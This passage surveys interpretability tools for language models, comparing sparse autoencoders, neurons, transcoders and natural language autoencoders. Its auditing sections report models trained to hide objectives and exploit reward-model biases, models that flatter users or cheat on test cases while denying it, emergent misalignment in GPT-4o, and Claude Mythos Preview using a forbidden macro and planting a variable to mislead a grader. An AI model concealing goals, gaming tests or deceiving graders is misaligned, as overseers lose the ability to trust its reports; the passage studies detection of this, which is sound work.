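Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts where latent $i$ is active, and $p(i,j)$ is the share where latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. The measure is 0 for independent latents and 1 for two that always appear together. If one latent is active in 2% of texts, the other in 3%, and both in 1.5%, the measure is about 0.77. Most pairs with high values are uninteresting, like "dog" and "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have different meanings.

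A dictionary of 65,536 latents has more than two billion possible pairs, which makes confirmation on new text even more important. In one test, researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The combinations were recovered using the latents, while a language model reading the same texts found them for only some shuffles of the data.

Their best example is Tulu 3, an open model whose training data is public. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompt co-occurred with a latent for hope in the answer, because many solutions ended with the stock sentence "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to add the sentence, especially when a problem had several parts and a named character. It also added the sentence when answering some coding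 questions with those features. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, made from the same base model, never wrote it.

The language-model baseline missed this correlation. A simple count of repeated phrases would probably have found the sentence, though perhaps not the kinds of prompt that triggered it. The sentence is harmless, but a model could learn an unwanted behavior in the same way.

One of their results doesn't fit the distinction between known and unknown concepts. They used the latents to search for texts with a property that the user describes, so the concept is known from the start, yet the latents matched or beat ordinary embeddings of whole texts. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an embedding returned a text about loops, while the latents returned a text that was stuck in one. The latents worked best on text similar to the autoencoder's training data.

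### Measuring overlap between benchmarks

*Qwen-Scope* applies the same idea to test questions for language models. If a benchmark's questions all activate the same latents, most of them are probably redundant. The Qwen Team calls the set of latents that a benchmark $D$ activates its footprint, $F(D)$, counting only the last token of each question. If $c_n$ is the average share of the footprint that $n$ random questions activate, the redundancy of a benchmark with $N$ questions is

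$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{1}{|F(D)|} \sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

If a benchmark has 100 questions and they all activate the same 50 latents, then $c_n$ is always 1 and the redundancy is 100/50 = 2. If each question instead activates 50 latents that no other question activates, the footprint has 5,000 latents, the $c_n$ add up to 50.5, and the redundancy is about 0.01.

The Qwen Team compared this measure with a direct one, how quickly random subsets of a benchmark reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of 26 checkpoints (saved versions of models in training). Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Using the first measure instead of the direct one would save a lot of computing, because it needs only one run of one model.

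Part of the correlation could come from benchmark size. A small fraction of a larger benchmark still contains many questions, which tends to raise both measures. Size can't explain all of it, because GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, was more redundant than a general-knowledge test with 3,000 questions. But the Qwen Team doesn't report how well the number of questions alone would have predicted redundancy.

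Footprints can also show whether one benchmark covers another. MATH, a set of competition problems, activated 63% of the latents in GSM8K's footprint, while GSM8K activated only 10% of those in MATH's. The Qwen Team concludes that anyone using MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That seems premature, because MATH still misses 37% of GSM8K's footprint. The two percentages also imply that MATH's footprint is about six times as large, so some of the overlap would occur by chance. Measuring footprint overlap takes little compute and can identify candidates for removal, which you can then check by comparing model rankings with and without them.

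### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

The hardest discovery task is finding a model's bad behavior without being told what to look for. In 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Sparse autoencoders were among the tools used, and the game became a leading example of what they could do. But semantic search, which finds the training documents closest in meaning to a query, also worked well. Marks takes this as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had realised, so fewer tasks need interpretability. Semantic search does, however, require access to the training data and enough of a suspicion to write the query.

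OpenAI researchers had more success with a model whose misbehaviour they could already see. Finetuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause using an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

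The researchers ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after finetuning and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity rose most. They then steered the model with each latent and selected the ten that most affected misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, was usually active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the finetuned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate morally questionable characters from its original training text, and that finetuning on bad answers made it play them more often.

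The latent's activity also rose when only 5% of the finetuning data was bad, a level at which the misalignment test still detected nothing. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

This is good evidence that latents can explain a surprising behaviour, but the search depended on knowing about the behaviour. Wang and colleagues used prompts that brought it out, and they could identify the cause by steering only because they could score the result. They also tried the first step without those prompts, comparing activity on the finetuning data alone. The toxic latent and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100 of 2.1 million, so someone reading the list might have become suspicious. The researchers say the autoencoder helped them find the cause faster than simpler methods would have, though they didn't measure this.

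*AuditBench*, which came after Peng and colleagues first made the claim about unknown concepts, is closer to a fair test of it. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with a tool that had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text.

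The autoencoder gave little benefit for any type of model. It helped most with a model that argued against regulating AI. The agent identified this model in 1 of 16 runs through conversation and in 8 of 16 when guided by latents about AI governance. Two tools that only prompted the model reached 15 of 16.

In some failures, the latents gave the agent a useful clue, but it didn't follow it up. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the test cases. The latents pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent also failed to follow up clues from other tools, and they think this may happen less as agents improve. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

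The autoencoder tool also listed the suspect model's most active latents on 50 general prompts without comparing them to the original model's, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after finetuning. Most latents that are active on a general prompt are unrelated to a hidden behaviour, and subtracting the original model's activity would remove many of them. *AuditBench* is therefore evidence against the broad claim that autoencoders are powerful tools for discovering unknowns, but it leaves the two-collection method largely untested.

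Anthropic uses similar methods before releasing models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, has sections on how the model's internal representations changed during training and on what happened when researchers inhibited representations linked to awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, the company trained an autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. The latents listed in the summary include strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. Researchers used gradients to estimate which latents mattered causally. This suggests that people with full access to a model find latents worth consulting, though a comparison with other tools would be stronger evidence.

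### Autoencoders as a clustering method

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, one researcher replied to Marks that sparse autoencoders belong with clustering and other unsupervised methods, and that they can suggest hypotheses about a model but nobody should expect them to find its true directions. Marks agreed, and described always having treated them as a fancy kind of clustering loosely linked to the model's mechanisms.

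This view fits the evidence from random seeds and different widths. Two runs of a clustering method can divide the same data differently even when the data has structure, and neither run has to be the correct one. Analysts look for groups that appear in both runs and check them against something outside the method. The view also lowers the standard an autoencoder has to meet, since a grouping can be useful without being complete. However, the same researcher thought it was still unclear whether autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to the model's activations nor compute-intensive training.

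Jiang and colleagues used latents to cluster 1,000 written solutions to GSM8K problems, keeping only the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The clusters separated solutions that used words like "first" and "then" from those that gave reasons with "so" and "since". Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or travel times, even when the researchers instructed an embedding model to group them by reasoning style. But the style clusters were less distinct than the subject clusters. When a language model assigned solutions to clusters using only the cluster descriptions, it correctly assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions in each style cluster, compared with over 90% for two of the three subject clusters from the standard embedding.

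Marks disagrees with the emphasis on discovery and puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability there. Marks sees more value in controlling a known part of a model's reasoning when no data can isolate it. For example, anyone might guess that the earlier classifier for professions had learned gender, but correcting the mistake is hard without examples that separate gender from profession. Latents can be used to correct it without such examples. The only other technique Marks knows of that could do this is a concept bottleneck network, which predicts from a list of concepts that people chose in advance.

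A more serious case is a model that might have learned to give either the answer it represents as true or the answer its human judges believe. These differ only on questions the judges get wrong. The judges can't label those questions correctly, so a linear probe has no training data that distinguishes the two ways of answering. If each had its own latent in a sparse autoencoder, you could suppress one and see how the model's answers change.

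There is still little practical evidence for this use. Marks became less confident that the method will succeed on harder cases after simply deleting gendered words worked, but was no less convinced by the argument. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, since people willing to put so much effort into interpretability could put it into making better data. The method also needs separate latents for the two concepts, and an autoencoder is most likely to merge concepts that always appear together in the text.

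If Marks is right, whether to use an autoencoder depends both on whether you already know the concept and on whether you can get examples that separate it from everything else. A probe or a trained vector will usually do better when you have such examples, but latents may be worth trying when you don't, even for a concept you could name from the start.

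## Neurons, transcoders and written explanations as alternatives

Sparse autoencoders are one of several tools that can search activations without labelled examples. Some researchers have gone back to studying the model's own neurons, which autoencoders were supposed to replace. Others train transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation, or train a language model to describe activations in sentences.

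### Reading neurons directly

In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two scores. If $x$ is the input to the MLP, neuron $i$ computes

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are vectors of weights and SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. The neuron then adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector. So a neuron, like a latent, has a rule for when it's active and a direction that it writes. One difference is that $a_i$ can be strongly negative, which makes the neuron write the opposite of $w_i$. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

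Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error and don't depend on an autoencoder's random seed. You still have to label the ones you use, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons (14,336 in each of its 32 layers).

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work compared latents with the coordinates of an MLP's output instead of with the neurons' activations $a_i$. The output is the sum of all the $a_i w_i$, and its coordinates have no more special status than those of the residual stream, which is partly why neurons did badly in those comparisons.

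They tested the difference by looking for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of units that is enough to produce a behaviour, in this case choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked every unit by its estimated effect on the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, kept the highest-ranked units and fixed the rest at their average values. Faithfulness is the share of the gap that remains. If the gap between "have" and "has" is 4 points in the full model, zero with every unit at its average, and 3.8 points with the circuit, then the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95.

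Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With a better estimate of effects, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, matching the latents of the Llama Scope autoencoders. Agreement is a simple behaviour, but neurons also worked for questions with a hidden step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

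### The case from Goodfire and Anthropic

In the October 2026 essay that disputed superposition, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The new figure of 90% depends on what counts as one job. One neuron detected "iy" early in training, then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job that broadened, not an arbitrary mixture. The figure also depends on how many weak activations you include. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges both points and presents the 90% as a rough guide from preliminary audits.

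Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, for example, it would have risen to 2.058, and the model would typically have given the correct token a probability about 6% lower.

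They also examined how each neuron's role varies across contexts. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect.

Finally, they had agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways. A language model given a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the inactive passages were random text, which made them easy to tell apart from the active ones. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. The simulated values repaired 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, counting only the damage that the test could repair. Agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything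 in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

These figures are best read alongside the paper's random-direction baselines. The experiments on random transformers showed that labelling methods can produce good scores for units that reflect nothing the model learned. If random directions had equally few modes, the low count would come from the method rather than the neurons.

In related work that Anthropic published the same month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by what they output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron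 has only one meaning, since a neuron could still do unrelated things on different occasions.

Across most of the model, neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

They used the J-lens to read what a neuron writes. It averages gradients over many token positions to find the concepts a direction represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt this average, so some readings will be wrong. Opinion within Anthropic also seems divided. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still described language model neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

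### Objections to the neuron results

Goodfire measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to find the fewest neurons each could keep on a token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased. The number of neurons needed still rose, because larger models have so many more of them.

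| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token, while a Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder uses at most 150 latents. This comparison favors the autoencoder, because replacing the MLP output at every layer with its reconstruction would almost certainly raise the loss by more than 2.9%. Still, 286,000 active neurons are too many for anyone to read. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons for verb agreement, but one grammatical choice uses far less of the model than predicting every kind of text.

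Goodfire's test also left out the shared expert, a part of each layer that processes every token. With it included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if you rank all of them together. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert processes only the tokens sent to it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

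*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection, about the choice of text. It argues that an explanation is most valuable when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and that it should tell you more than the prompt does. The post asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The problem is arguably worse for autoencoders, because on strange text their reconstructions can fail as well as their labels. A neuron's label can fail too, but its activation is still exactly what the model computed.

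The most important limit for anyone choosing between the two is that MLP neurons don't decompose the residual stream. After layer $l$, the stream is

$$r_l = \text{embedding} + \sum_{k \le l} \text{attention}_k + \sum_{k \le l} \sum_i a_{k,i}\,w_{k,i}$$

Neurons cover only the last term, which already has more than 200,000 parts by the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose attention has moved the fact that a user is angry from an earlier token to the current one. An autoencoder on the residual stream can represent that fact there with one latent, while the neurons at the current token might not show it at all.

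Neurons can still do some of the jobs that sparse autoencoders are used for. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Neurons are particularly suited to this comparison because an autoencoder trained on the original model may fit the finetuned one poorly.

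### Transcoders and the tracing of computation

If $x$ is the input to an MLP and $y$ is its output, an autoencoder trained on the output minimises the first of these errors and a transcoder minimises the second:

$$\|y - D(E(y))\|^2 \qquad\qquad \|y - D(E(x))\|^2$$

$E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder, and both methods also keep the code sparse. The autoencoder encodes the output that the MLP has already computed. A transcoder's encoder doesn't receive that output, so the transcoder must learn a sparse approximation of the MLP's computation.

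This makes tracing much easier. Each transcoder latent reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. If latent $i$ in an early layer has value $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer has encoder row $e_j$, then $i$ directly adds

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to $j$'s score on the same token. If $f_i$ is 4 and the dot product is 0.3, latent $j$'s score rises by 1.2. The dot product, often called a virtual weight, is the same for every text. The later layer also rescales its input, and attention carries information between tokens, so tracing methods usually hold both of these fixed at their values for the text under study. With autoencoders before and after an MLP, the effect of one latent on another has to pass through the MLP itself, where it depends on everything else that is active.

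*DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders and autoencoders in FLUX.1, an image-generation model, using identical architectures and training for both. It tests them at three depths in both the image and text streams. In all six cases, the transcoders were about as accurate as the autoencoders at the same L0, or modestly better. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) also favours transcoders. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features correspond to neurons already in the model. If that holds widely, some of the compute used to train a transcoder goes to rediscovering neurons that you could read directly, without training anything.

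A single transcoder takes about as much compute to train as an autoencoder, but tracing a behaviour through the whole model requires one at every layer. Publicly released sets can save you from training them yourself. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, used one for Qwen3 with 163,840 latents per transcoder.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the input of one MLP and helps to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. A feature that several layers strengthen in turn can then appear once in the traced circuit instead of once per layer. This design needs a separate decoder matrix for each pair of reading and writing layers, so a model with 36 layers needs 666 decoders instead of 36. At Qwen3-8B's dimensions and 163,840 latents per layer, the total number of weights would grow from about 48 billion to about 470 billion.

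Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model's computation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) cites a post whose title includes the claim that these transcoders "are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits". The sparsity objective could cause this. Suppose layer 5 of a model detects a city and layer 10 uses this to work out the state. Ordinary transcoders need an active latent at each of these layers. A cross-layer transcoder can sometimes use a single latent at layer 5 to write both outputs, which is sparser but hides the second step.

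Virtual weights can also be misleading. Turner and colleagues explain that because so many latents share one residual stream, some pairs have large virtual weights even though they never interact on real text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two latents were never active together. It is therefore better to trace circuits on actual examples and confirm them by intervening on the model. A transcoder offers little beyond an autoencoder to someone who only wants to know whether a concept is present.

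### Explanations in plain language

A natural language autoencoder uses a written paragraph as its code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model they want to study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $h$ the activation, training minimises

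$$\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

averaged over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser can't, because the error has no usable slope with respect to a choice of words, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with below-average error more likely. If three explanations have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the last becomes more likely and the first less.

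This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty to keep the verbaliser from drifting too far. Training on the summaries alone brought explained variance to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced it only slightly, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

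The explanations also have some causal connection to behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to complete a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. At sufficient strength the model stopped writing "rabbit", though the edit worked only about half the time and some of the new lines were odd.

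Anthropic used the method in its audits of unreleased models. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply, and often before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's written output never mentioned this.

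Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs that a model represents its situation as a test. These signs appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The percentages are useful for comparing tests but not as absolute rates, because the researchers flagged a transcript if the explanation for any of 50 sampled tokens showed such a sign. In a test involving blackmail, the explanations showed fewer signs than the model's own written reasoning.

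### The auditing benchmark and invented details

For a more systematic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with a concealed objective from Anthropic's 2025 audit. Its training had included documents about 52 supposed biases in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model had learned to exploit most of these biases. An AI agent succeeded if it discovered that the model was exploiting known biases. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

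Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. They had latents for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the verbaliser and reconstructor started as copies of the suspect model, so their weights already contained information from the documents about biases. Both tools then trained on general text that didn't include those documents. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model. The agent still failed in more than five out of six runs. The result is good evidence that written explanations can reveal something latents miss, but it comes from one model. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from a later layer didn't mention reward models.

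The biggest risk with written explanations is invented detail. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred on nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check because the verbaliser is a capable language model and could infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers recommend confirming important findings with another method.

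Written explanations also take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. Explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer means generating around 500,000 tokens, while an autoencoder needs only a matrix multiplication per token of the answer. The researchers have released trained versions for several open models, so you may not need to train one yourself. Written explanations make most sense when you want ideas about a few dozen tokens in a puzzling answer, while an autoencoder is far more practical for searching millions of tokens.

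This method and the return to neurons are both part of a wider change at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has moved over the past year from trying to decompose models completely towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

### Cheap baselines and a comparison

It makes sense to try simpler methods before using any of these tools. Principal component analysis takes only minutes. Its components aren't sparse, so they often mix concepts, but *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that they gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Clustering is just as quick and works well for sorting texts into groups, but it usually puts each activation in only one group, even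 if several features are present.

You can also ask the model directly, for instance whether the preceding conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model may then combine clues it hadn't combined earlier, or may not answer honestly. If you have the training data, searching it can work even better. In the auditing benchmark, agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the incriminating documents almost immediately. Natural language autoencoders gave them no further benefit.

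The table assumes that you have to set each method up yourself. Public releases reduce the cost of autoencoders, transcoders and natural language autoencoders.

| Method | Labels needed | Set-up cost | Output | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | Hours on one GPU per layer | Tens or hundreds of active latents per token | Searching many texts for unexpected patterns |
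| MLP neurons | None | Only labelling | An activation for every neuron | Studying MLPs; comparing a finetuned model with its original |
| Transcoder | None | Like an autoencoder, but at every layer you trace | Latents that link an MLP's input to its output | Tracing how a model computes an answer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | None | Many times higher | Latents that write to several layers | Shorter circuits, if you can check them |
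| Natural language autoencoder | None, but it needs written summaries to start | Days on many GPUs | A paragraph per activation | Ideas about a few puzzling tokens |
| Linear probe | Examples with and without the concept | Seconds | One score | Detecting a known concept |
| Difference-in-means vector | A few dozen examples of each kind | Minutes | One direction | Steering with adjustable strength |
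| Prompting or finetuning | None for prompts; examples for finetuning | None for prompts; hours for finetuning | Changed behaviour | Controlling a model |
| Principal components | None | Minutes | Directions ranked by variance | Finding dominant directions |
| Clustering | None | Minutes | Groups of texts or tokens | Sorting a collection |
| Questioning the model | None | None | A written answer | A first check |
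| Searching the training data | None, but you need the data | A search index | Matching documents | Finding where a behaviour came from |
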